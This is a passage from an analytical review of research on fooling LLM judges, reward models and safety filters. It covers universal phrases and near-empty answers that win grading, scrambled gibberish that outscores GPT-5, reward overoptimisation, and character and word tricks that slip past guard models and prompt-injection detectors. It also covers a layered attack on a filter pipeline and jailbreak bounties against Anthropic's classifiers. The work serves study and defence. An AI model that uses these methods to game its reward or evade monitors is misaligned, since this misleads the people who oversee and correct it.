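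The results rule out the possibility that the judge compares two texts by internally scoring each one separately and picking the higher score. If it did, a phrase that adds a point to any text would win almost every comparison, and the search should have found it. Putting a normal text beside the attacked one must change how the judge processes the added words, but the experiments don't show how.

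Raina and colleagues also tried Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a white-box method that uses the gradient to shortlist replacement words and then tests them. They report that it was less effective than their own greedy search. One plausible reason is that a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but swapping a word is a large change, so the shortlist can be wrong. The greedy search measures the actual effect of every word, which is practical when the phrase is short and the judge is small. However, the test was uneven because it started GCG from phrases that the greedy search had already found, and a phrase with an average rank of 1.03 could hardly improve. GCG worsened that rank to 2.42, and for replies it worsened 1.07 to 3.56 out of six. These results show that GCG did not improve a nearly perfect phrase, but they don't show which method would work better from a fresh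 start.

### Answers with nothing in them

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, accidentally found a cruder weakness. They were training a model to answer questions, with Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, as the judge. The judge saw the question, a reference answer and the model's response, and was supposed to give a reward of 1 if the response matched the reference and 0 otherwise. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of the responses were the same short introduction to some reasoning, with nothing after it. The judge accepted about 90% of the responses as correct.

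Zhao and colleagues then tested ten near-empty responses on a range of judges. Four were not words, such as a single punctuation mark, and six were generic openings that promised a solution, three of them in languages other than English. The researchers submitted each response as the answer to 18,252 questions, drawn from two sets of general questions and three of mathematics questions. Every acceptance was an error, so the false positive rate is the ASR over all questions. The table compares this rate with each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a public test of how well judges match ordinary answers to a reference.

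| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Near-empty answers accepted, average | Highest rate for one response on one set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.0% | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
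| Multi-sub RM | 95.0% | 1.1% | 11.5% |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 80%" matches the average for the worst judge. The worst single case was 95.1%.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of these rates. Qwen2.5-72B and Multi-sub RM, a smaller model trained to check answers against a reference, differ by less than one percentage point in accuracy, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted about 60 times as many near-empty answers. Larger models weren't consistently harder to fool either. In the Qwen2.5 family, acceptance was lowest in the smallest model, which barely agreed with human markers, rose at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

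Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution, overlooking the response. When they removed the question from the prompt, the average acceptance rate of Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. This fits their explanation, since a judge can't solve a question it hasn't been given. But on one of the two general sets, the rate only fell from 62.3% to 50.1%, so their explanation can't be complete.

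These attacks differ in some clear ways from the adversarial examples that researchers study in images. Nobody took an answer that the judge had marked correctly and altered it slightly, and finding the error took hardly any search. If the image-based account applied, a directed search should beat random changes by a wide margin, but here almost any start to an answer fooled the judge, even with nothing after it. The more likely explanation is a gap in what the judges had learned, because a model trained on full attempts at a solution rarely sees a punctuation mark in their place. The repair supports this explanation, since adding 20,000 bare opening sentences, labelled as wrong, to a judge's training data brought acceptance of the ten test responses close to zero, even though none of the ten were in the added data.

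On balance, a gap in training explains most of what Zhao and colleagues found, but two observations complicate that explanation. GPT-4o accepted one variant of an opening on 7.6% of the arithmetic questions and a nearly identical variant on 36.6%, and this sensitivity to small changes resembles the image case. Zhao and colleagues also tested the repaired judges with the same ten responses and did not run a new search against them, so other errors could remain.

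### Fifteen attacks on the same judges

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, put fifteen attacks into one test framework, RobustJudge. They took examples from eight tasks, including translation, summaries, code and mathematics. Each example came with a good reference answer, and a small model wrote a deliberately poor one, which people checked. Eight attacks follow a fixed recipe, such as adding an instruction to the judge, a fake end to the task, or invented reasoning in favour of the poor answer. The other seven involve a search. In some, another language model rewrites the answer in response to the judge's scores. The rest include GCG and Raina and colleagues' greedy method.

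Li, Xu and colleagues compared all fifteen attacks on translations, using four judges with seven or eight billion parameters each. A fixed text that combined several tricks worked best against every judge, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 94.55% when the judge scored one answer and 51.06% when it compared the poor answer with the reference. Invented reasoning was the second-best fixed method. Among the search methods, rewriting the whole answer worked best. The white-box methods and word-by-word search transferred poorly from the models they were developed on, and on average they did not raise scores after accounting for changes in quality.

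With the plainest grading prompt, three of the fixed attacks led Mistral-7B to pass over the good translation in 38–43% of comparisons, compared with 5–25% for the other three judges.

In a wider test with ten judges and seven attacks, Li, Xu and colleagues found no family of judges that was consistently robust. Four models gave these averages:

- JudgeLM-13B, a model trained for judging, had the lowest ASR at 62.26%, but single attacks on it ranged from 27% to 96%.
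- GPT-4o had an ASR of 71.26% and the smallest average rise in score.
- GPT-5 had an ASR of 82.82%, although the rise in score averaged only about 1.2 points out of ten.
- gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had an ASR of 92.10%. An attack telling it to disregard its earlier instructions had an ASR of 99.72%, the highest that the study states, with an average rise equivalent to 8.6 points.

These percentages are less alarming than they look. When the judge scores a single answer, the study counts an attack as successful if the judge's score rises more than an automatic measure of the answer's quality does. A rise of one point out of ten can be enough. An attack can even succeed without changing the judge's score, if the added text lowers the quality measure. The size of the rise in the judge's score is therefore more informative than the ASR, and by that standard GPT-5 was much harder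 to manipulate than gpt-oss-120B.

The figure for comparisons counts every case in which the judge fails to choose the reference, even those where it would have failed without an attack, and a judge that guessed at random would reach 50%. So the drop from 94.55% to 51.06% is weak evidence that comparing answers is safer. Raina and colleagues provide better evidence because they used the same measure, average rank, for both methods. Li, Xu and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded less often when one judge had to choose among more than two answers. Chance explains part of this, since a random choice would pick the attacked answer half the time from two answers but a third of the time from three.

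They also tested a commercial judging service from Alibaba Cloud on one flawed answer. Five fixed recipes barely changed its scores. When they used a search to rewrite the answer and then appended repetitive, irrelevant text, the overall score varied between about 4 and 8 out of 10 as the length changed. Because they tested only one answer, this shows only that such swings are possible.

### Apologies and other signs of safety

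*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) concludes that LLM judges of safety are not robust to superficial additions. Praise is unlikely to convince a judge that a text is safe, and the paper instead uses phrases that tend to accompany safe answers. Language models often apologise when they refuse a harmful request, and they commonly follow a refusal with an offer to help with something else. Citations also tend to accompany safe answers, particularly on topics prone to misinformation. Except in a test of length, the added text was the same for every answer, so each of these additions is a universal attack, found without a search.

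Such additions exploit fragile features that anyone can read, as the brief refusal that misled GPT-4o-mini did. A judge could avoid this error by giving those features less weight, but they help it judge correctly when there is no attacker.

### A judge released in 2026

All the judges in the experiments above date from 2025 or earlier. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, October 2026) tested Jev, the commercial judge that returns probabilities and generates no text. The paper began with fixed attack recipes, including a version of the combined attack that ranked first in RobustJudge and a forged copy of Jev's own answer. None of these recipes reversed a correct verdict in 10,240 paired tests on emails.

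A black-box search that used only the probabilities Jev returned did much better. The main experiments covered nine collections of text, each with its own yes-or-no question, such as whether a news report is about sport. The added phrase was not allowed to contain any word naming the subject of the question, so the right answer stayed the same. Searching separately for each document reversed 58 of 180 correct and confident verdicts, or 32%.

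Liu and colleagues then looked for one phrase per collection, using ten documents to find it and different ones to test it. These universal phrases reversed 114 of 264 verdicts (43%), while a neutral, irrelevant note reversed none. None of the phrases contained an instruction to the judge. Versions with words removed or rearranged reversed at most 4% of verdicts overall, so the effect depends on particular words in a particular order. These phrases are much closer to adversarial examples for image classifiers than the near-empty answers are, because they have to be found by search and similar text has almost no effect.

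A short universal phrase can still fool Jev, as older work found with earlier judges, but the fixed recipes that worked on those judges don't work on Jev. How far this extends to other current judges is less clear, because Jev differs in design from a general language model prompted to grade, and most of the questions here were about a text's topic, not its quality or safety. The moderation test of GPT-6 Astra doesn't settle this either, because some of the changed verdicts may have been right.

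### How much of the effect is universal?

On FlanT5-xl, Raina and colleagues' phrase raised the average score of every summarising system's summaries by between 0.95 and 1.13 points, even though their search used summaries from only two of the 16 systems. The phrase therefore didn't reach its high average by working extremely well on some texts and not at all on others. Nearly all of the effect was common to all the systems, as the linear account predicts.

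For Jev, universal phrases reversed 43% of verdicts and tailored ones 32%. On a collection of encyclopedia entries, the rates were 63% and 5%. Tailoring brought no visible advantage here, but the universal search had a larger budget, so these results don't show that tailoring is useless. A search that averages over ten documents may also be less likely to get stuck on the peculiarities of one.

The phrases did not always work, however. They reversed from 10% of verdicts on news reports to 67% on patents. When Liu and colleagues moved each phrase to the other collections, which also changed the question, it reversed an average of 18% of verdicts. One phrase, which came from full-length scientific papers and a question about computer science, transferred far better than the rest, reversing 90–100% of verdicts in five other collections.

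Part of this variation may come from how close each verdict already was to changing. Liu and colleagues also had Jev rate records of AI agents' actions for harm on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 or more means "unsafe". For each of two test sets, they searched for one phrase that would lower the ratings. Each phrase lowered the ratings of all 30 unsafe records on which they tested it, whereas neutral filler of the same length lowered at most two. But the verdict changed to "safe" for only 30% of the records in one set and 3% in the other, because most ratings started too far above the threshold.

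## Can reward models be made to prefer gibberish or bad answers?

Training can exploit a reward model's errors without an outside attacker, because it searches for answers that score high. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. An error only has to make a bad answer outscore a good one, whereas with Jev it had to push a score across a threshold.

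### When more training makes answers worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how optimising a language model against a reward model goes wrong. Asking people to rate answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a reward model with six billion parameters as the true or "gold" reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold reward rose at first and then fell, an effect they call overoptimisation.

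They optimised in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In both cases they measured how far the result had moved from the original language model, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward R followed these curves:

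best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly errors reduce it. On the first curve, the gold reward peaks at half the distance at which the gain falls to zero. On the second, it peaks at about 37% (1/e) of that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the decline was slower, and more training data also helped. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the second formula also fits training methods that use no separate reward model, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold reward.

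Random error in the scores doesn't easily explain the decline. If a score is true quality plus noise, some of the highest-scoring answers are there because noise raised their scores, so true quality rises less than the score does. But if the noise were normally distributed, true quality would still keep rising. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to answers that no longer resemble the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers might have been better throughout that data, and a reward model that learned this would keep rewarding length even after it stopped helping. Length would then be a useful but fragile feature, and training would exploit it without anyone designing an attack.

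The gold model was itself a reward model, so exploiting any weakness it shared with the smaller ones would have looked like real improvement. The curves may therefore understate the problem.

### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Answers from an overoptimised model are usually still readable. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a search could also find high-scoring text that any reader would recognise as nonsense. A language model trained in the normal way starts out writing fluent text and may never produce anything else, so they scrambled the attacking model's output before passing it to the reward model.

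A language model's output is a sequence of numbers, each standing for a token in its vocabulary. In one version of the attack, Qwen3-8B wrote a response and the researchers looked up its numbers in a Llama model's vocabulary, where they stand for different tokens. In the other version, Llama-3.1-8B wrote the response and the researchers replaced almost every token with another, using a fixed random shuffle of the vocabulary. Both versions turned a fluent response into gibberish, which the reward model then scored as an answer to the user's prompt.

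The attacking model wrote eight responses to each prompt. Training then made each response more or less likely depending on

(its score − the average score of the eight) / (the standard deviation of the eight scores).

The scramble stayed the same, so the attacking model gradually learned to write text that scored highly once scrambled. The attack is black-box because it needs only the reward model's scores.

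Zhang and colleagues trained on 10,000 prompts from real conversations and tested on 100 others, with eight responses per prompt. They counted a response as a success if it scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of how well reward models pick the better answer. The other target was a related model built on Qwen3-8B, for which the two language models swapped roles. Scores can be compared only within the same reward model.

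| Text scored | Llama-based target: mean score | Success rate | Qwen-based target: mean score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Attack through another model's vocabulary | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Attack through a shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

The winning texts mix fragments of several languages with pieces of computer code and are very repetitive. When the prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, one such text scored +43.75 and GPT-5's story scored +30.63. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 26.3-point gap between the best attack's mean score and GPT-5's would mean that a person had only about four chances in a trillion of preferring the GPT-5 answer. Any careful reader would readily prefer GPT-5's answers, so the winning texts meet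 the definition of adversarial examples.

The random tokens make this a direct test of abundance, the prediction that errors are rare among random inputs but easy to find by search. None of the 800 random sequences beat GPT-5's answer on the Llama-based model, so the true rate is probably below 0.4%. Eight random sequences for the same prompt typically scored between −4.16 and −2.33, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.6, and GPT-5's mean is more than 30 standard deviations higher. The attacking model's own text is an even closer comparison. Before training, its responses through the shuffled vocabulary averaged −18.15 and 9 of 800 succeeded, while all 800 succeeded with the same shuffle after training.

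This is very different from the near-empty answers that fooled LLM judges, where almost any opening phrase worked. It also differs from the image experiments, because the attack doesn't make small changes to a particular answer. The results therefore show that high-scoring gibberish exists for nearly every prompt, but not that small changes to nearly any answer would produce it. The winning texts are also repetitive while the random ones are not, and there was no test of random fragments repeated many times, which would have shown how much repetition alone contributes to the high scores.

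Zhang and colleagues cut responses from the first version of the attack at 256-token intervals and scored what was left with the Llama-based model. The shortest pieces had negative scores, and even at 1,792 tokens the average was only about +7. It jumped to over +30 when the last 256 tokens were included. If many tokens each added a little to the score, as in the linear account, the score should have climbed steadily, so the jump suggests that the tokens work in combination. It doesn't show that length itself is the cause, because the researchers only cut text from the end, and the last 256 tokens may contain something that would raise the score anywhere in the response.

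### Bad answers found through disagreement

Gibberish is easy to recognise as a bad answer. For readable text, an automatic search needs some other sign that a high score is wrong. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used a second reward model for this. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write answers that the target scores highly and the second model scores very low. If R₁ is the target's score and R₂ is the second model's, an answer earns

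R₁ − λ × R₂

as long as R₁ is above the target's average score for ordinary answers to that prompt. Answers below that average always earn less. Both scores are scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and λ was between 8 and 12. With λ = 10, an answer that scores 1 on the target and −2 on the second model earns 21, while one that scores 3 and 2 earns −17. The search therefore settles for a slightly above-average score on the target and puts most of its effort into answers that the second model rates as terrible. In a version without the extra weight on the second model, the success rate in a simulated setting was 16%, compared with 93% for the full method.

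Very large disagreements between two reward models usually mean that the answer is poor, but small ones seem to be mostly noise. In the simulated setting, where a large reward model again supplied the true quality, disagreement was almost unrelated to quality for ordinary answers (a correlation of −0.05). For the answers that Adv-RM found, the correlation was −0.70. Adv-RM can't find errors that both models make.

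Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three leading reward models and checked the results with people and two LLM judges. An attack counted as successful if the target reward model scored one of two answers higher and the person or LLM judge preferred the other. Four people assessed 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced them. For comparison, the researchers also trained a language model in the ordinary way, but for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

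| Target | Adv-RM success, people | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B | Ordinary overlong training, people | Weakness that Adv-RM found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% | Answers that repeat the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% | Answers without punctuation |

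With about 50 pairs each, the difference between 83% and 79% could easily be due to chance. The three weaknesses are also not equally serious. An answer that only repeats the prompt is useless, but one without punctuation can still be correct and useful, so for the largest model a success often means only that people preferred the other answer to the high-scoring one.

Llama 405B confirmed 24% of the attacks on the Nemotron 70B model, while people confirmed 83%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may fool LLM judges as well. Nemotron 70B and Llama 405B both come from the Llama family, so the same attacks could fool both, although DeepSeek-R1 also confirmed fewer attacks on Nemotron 70B than people did. Each target had its own weakness, and attacks on one model worked weakly or not at all on the others.

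### How much of this is ordinary brittleness?

Some of these failures may not need a search. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 fixed changes to pairs of answers from the first RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is known to be better. The researchers designed the changes without looking at how any particular model reacted. Most of the changes affect both answers alike, so the better answer should stay better. They tested ten leading reward models, seven that score answers and three that pick one of two. The table shows how often three of the ten ranked the better answer first, before and after some of the changes. The starting values vary because not every change suits every pair.

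| Change | Skywork-Reward Llama 8B | Skywork-Reward Gemma 27B | Skywork-Critic Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks around each text | 91% → 92% | 79% → 77% | 95% → 95% |
| Random web address added | 92% → 89% | 85% → 83% | 93% → 93% |
| Typing errors in 30% of words | 91% → 87% | 83% → 66% | 92% → 90% |
| Automatic paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 83% → 68% | 92% → 82% |
| Letters replaced by lookalikes | 90% → 59% | 83% → 63% | 92% → 59% |
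| Answer formats swapped (mathematics) | 95% → 73% | 91% → 71% | 97% → 83% |
| Misleading comments in code | 93% → 22% | 80% → 39% | 99% → 42% |

Meaningless additions barely reduced these models' accuracy, but paraphrasing lowered it by 10 to 16 percentage points. Some of that drop may be legitimate, since the model that wrote the paraphrases could have changed the meaning or made a good answer slightly worse. Lookalike letters brought all three models close to the 50% expected from guessing, and that drop can't be explained the same way because a reader can hardly see the change.

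The mathematics result arose because the correct solutions in RewardBench all presented the final answer in one format and the wrong solutions all used another. Swapping the formats left the mathematics unchanged but lowered the 8B model's accuracy by about 22 points. Part of its high test score had therefore come from the format, which is the kind of useful but fragile feature that the features account describes. Test scores are also a poor guide to which model is best, because the most accurate of the seven scoring models lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes.

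Most of the changes made the models less reliable without favouring the worse answer, so accuracy moved towards 50%. The misleading comments did favour the worse answer, by labelling every line of correct code as bad and every line of wrong code as good, and eight of the ten models then chose the wrong code more often than not. When both answers carried the same "bad" label, the 8B model's accuracy stayed at 93%, so the difference between the labels misled it, not the clutter. This attack works through the meaning of the comments, and someone could design it by hand.

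Brittleness of this kind can't account for Zhang and colleagues' results. A brittle model ranks answers less reliably after a harmless change, whereas their search moved gibberish from far below GPT-5's answers to above nearly all of them. Wu and colleagues likewise expect attacks tailored to a model to do more damage than their fixed changes. Adv-RM's findings fall between brittleness and Zhang and colleagues' results. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' token patterns, repeating the prompt or leaving out punctuation is something a person could think of and test by hand, so Adv-RM's search may have found cases of brittleness that a longer list of fixed changes would also have caught.

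### Would ordinary training find the gibberish?

Developers usually don't let a language model chase the reward without restraint. The standard objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model:

reward − β × KL divergence,

where β is now the weight of the penalty. Zhang and colleagues set this weight to zero, and the formula for Adv-RM's reward contains no such term either. Their attacks therefore show what a reward model will score highly, and not what a model trained in the usual way would write.

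A rough calculation shows how much the KL penalty could matter. Suppose a trained model always wrote one particular gibberish text of 2,048 tokens, and the original model would have given each token a probability of one in a thousand. The KL divergence would be 2,048 × ln 1,000, or about 14,100. For a gain of 26.3 points to outweigh the penalty, β would have to be below about 0.002. Repetitive text is easier to predict, so its divergence would be smaller but still large. By comparison, picking the best of 60,000 ordinary answers gives a divergence of only about 10.

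Even without a penalty, ordinary training might not find high-scoring gibberish. The scrambled responses scored −18.15 on average before the attacking model had learned anything, far below fluent answers. A model that starts from fluent language would probably have to produce very low-scoring text first, and training discourages every step in that direction. Scrambling avoided this problem by starting the search among gibberish. Consistent with this, Bukharin and colleagues' overlong training run often produced good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting, and people confirmed an error in only about a fifth of the pairs.

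But a penalty on drift doesn't repair the reward model. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, it had about the same effect as stopping the training earlier, and the gold reward at any given distance from the original model was no better. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, describe a limit on drift as the consensus recipe and ask how large it should be. In their simplified model, the achievable gain grows with

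√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. Raising K much beyond log M brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. Their experiments, with a large reward model again in place of people, fit the predicted dependence on M well. But the safe limit rises very slowly. If the gain is proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases it by only about 40%.

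A limit on drift also gives little protection when a reward model overrates bad answers that read like ordinary text. The bare introductions that took over in Zhao and colleagues' training run are fluent, so a model can learn to produce them with far less drift than gibberish would require. In ordinary training, readable shortcuts like these are a more likely danger than gibberish.

The penalty does not constrain an outsider who writes the text. Bukharin and colleagues note that developers also use reward models to select training data and to moderate outputs. Someone who could repeatedly submit text to such a system and see its scores could run Zhang and colleagues' search against it, since the search requires only that access. A filter for improbable text would probably catch the results, but the reward model's score would not be enough to identify them.

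## How well do filters on a model's inputs and outputs withstand evasion?

Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues tested Google's toxicity filter in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017). They changed the spelling or punctuation of the insults in nine sample comments, and the filter's scores fell from 79–91% to 2–20%. A change that worked in one comment usually worked in others too. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports that the filter has not significantly improved.

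### Guard models on unfamiliar prompts

Current guard models are far larger, but unfamiliar prompts still get past them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guard models on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Public collections supplied 1,300 of the prompts, mainly ordinary conversations and jailbreaks (prompts written to get a language model past its safety measures). Young wrote the other 145 for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate guard, judging 85.3% of all prompts correctly, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

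Part of such a gap can come from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, so a guard that hardly ever flags anything will look much worse on the new set. The last two columns of the table correct for this by counting only harmful prompts. They are calculated from Young's totals, which don't show how each guard judged the 10 harmless new prompts, so they are given as ranges.

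| Guard model | Correct, public prompts | Correct, new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–84% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
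| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The three most accurate guards did get much worse, but Llama Guard 3 8B's 26-point gap disappears, because it missed nearly four fifths of the harmful prompts in both sets. A small gap also doesn't mean that a guard filters well. Young recommends choosing a guard mainly by how well it generalises, which would put Granite Guardian 3.2 5B first, but it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set and misjudged a third of the harmless ones.

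Young also reports that smaller guards did better than larger ones from the same family. The one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 caught 58% of the harmful prompts, compared with 22% for the eight-billion-parameter version, but it also wrongly flagged 36% of the harmless prompts, compared with 3% for the larger one. The two versions seem to differ more in their threshold for flagging a prompt than in their ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

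Two of the guards sometimes answered the prompt as a chat assistant would instead of classifying it. Nvidia's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses, and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B did so in 11.1%. Some of these answers contained material that the guard was supposed to block. Young suspects that the models' original training as assistants overrode their later training as classifiers.

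These results are not yet evidence for the geometry of adversarial examples. Young sent each prompt once and did not search for evasions by revising it after seeing the verdict. Poor generalisation could explain the drop, since most of the new prompts present a request as business or research, and a guard trained on blunt requests may have seen few like them. Contamination could also explain it, because the 91% would overstate the guards' performance if they had seen the public prompts in training. Young acknowledges that the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

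Some of the labels are also debatable. One of Young's examples of a new prompt asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving away access), and a guard may well be right to let it through.

### Detectors that each fail differently

In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) altered prompts to get them past six detectors of jailbreaks and of prompt injections (texts that slip an attacker's instructions into what a model reads). Some methods changed individual characters by fixed rules, while others searched for changes to the words that most affected the detector's output. The table shows the average share of altered prompt injections that passed.

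| Detector | Character changes | Word changes |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, version 1 | 77% | 95% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 20% | 68% |
| Microsoft Azure Prompt Shield | 72% | 63% |
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 88% | 15% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 70% | 3% |

The sixth detector, from Nvidia, handles only jailbreaks. It let through 73% of jailbreaks with character changes and 65% of those with word changes. The most effective single method got every prompt past every detector.

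None of the detectors withstood both kinds of change. Meta's Prompt Guard stopped nearly all the word changes but missed most of the character changes, and the second version of Protect AI's detector had the opposite weakness. A test that used only one kind would have ranked them wrongly. The character changes needed no search, so they are more like the lookalike letters that caused errors in reward models than like adversarial examples for images.

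Hackett and colleagues' ASR includes any prompts that would have passed the detector unaltered. It also doesn't measure whether the model behind the detector then followed the prompt. Four of the five authors work for Mindgard, a security vendor with a commercial reason to publicise such weaknesses.

### An attack on the whole pipeline

An attacker who gets past an input filter still needs the model to understand and answer the request, and a second filter may check the answer. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built such a pipeline from open models and counted an attack as successful only if an LLM judge gave the final answer the highest possible harmfulness score.

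Their best filters used Gemma 2, a general language model from Google with nine billion parameters, prompted with a few labelled examples. Applied to both inputs and outputs, this few-shot-prompted classifier did better than ShieldGemma, which Google had made by training the same model further for moderation. On ClearHarm, a set of requests with no innocent use, it reduced the success rate of earlier attacks to 0%.

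McKenzie and colleagues then designed an attack for this pipeline. It succeeded on 71% of the ClearHarm requests, even though they had set the filters to refuse 15% of harmless requests, a rate they call impractically high for most uses. A request counted as a success if any of 40 rephrasings worked. The search took 507 hours on a high-end graphics processor, or about $1,500 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. A version developed without access to the target pipeline succeeded on 33%.

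Several layers of filters give more protection when an attacker can't test them separately. Suppose a pipeline has three layers with independent errors, and each lets through one attempt in 1,000. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attempt worked needs about a billion attempts. If every refusal shows which layer produced it, the attacker can work on one layer at a time and needs about 3,000. McKenzie and colleagues therefore advise developers to make all refusals look alike and to run every check even after one has flagged the attempt, so that response times don't reveal which layer refused.

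Real layers are less independent than those in this example. Text that defeats a filter can distract the model behind it, and McKenzie and colleagues found that combinations of individually successful attacks varied in how well they worked. Even the best combination was less successful than an earlier attack on the model without filters, so the layers still gave some protection. The 0% came from attacks designed for models without filters. To measure a pipeline's robustness, developers therefore have to attack all of it at once, with attacks designed for it.

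### Filters trained from written rules

People have spent thousands of hours attacking Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the input and output filters that Sharma and colleagues built for Claude. The published results come from Anthropic itself and from HackerOne, its partner for bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find weaknesses).

The constitution in the name is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden. A language model without safety training writes requests that cover every category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. The developer then translates these texts, paraphrases them and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model generates new attacks, and harmless texts from contractors help limit false alarms.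 If a new danger appears, the developer can edit the list and generate new training data. Because the data include attacked examples, this is a form of robust training, which, according to the theory, should succeed only in part.

In the first large test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype filter and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people took an active part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

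But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was unusable as a product. The participants also seem to have got around the grading more often than the filters. An LLM judge awarded points for technical details, and some of the highest-scoring answers were simply very long. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these were much less useful than their scores suggest.

A later, practical version caused the 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals mentioned earlier and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. In automated tests, the model with filters refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds that Sharma and colleagues had kept out of the training data, compared with 14% without filters.

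Anthropic then invited the public to attack a guarded model from 3 to 10 February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. The day before the challenge ended, Anthropic's Jan Leike estimated that participants had spent about 3,700 hours on it, according to The Decoder. Four teams shared $55,000, and one of them passed all eight levels with a single universal jailbreak. The earlier effort was somewhat longer and failed, but its questions and participants were different.

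### The version of 2026

Separate input and output filters can both miss a harm that is obvious when the request and answer are read together, and attackers had exploited this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, replaced the pair with one filter that reads the whole exchange. This took more compute, so the researchers then added a smaller filter in front, which passes only suspicious exchanges to the larger one.

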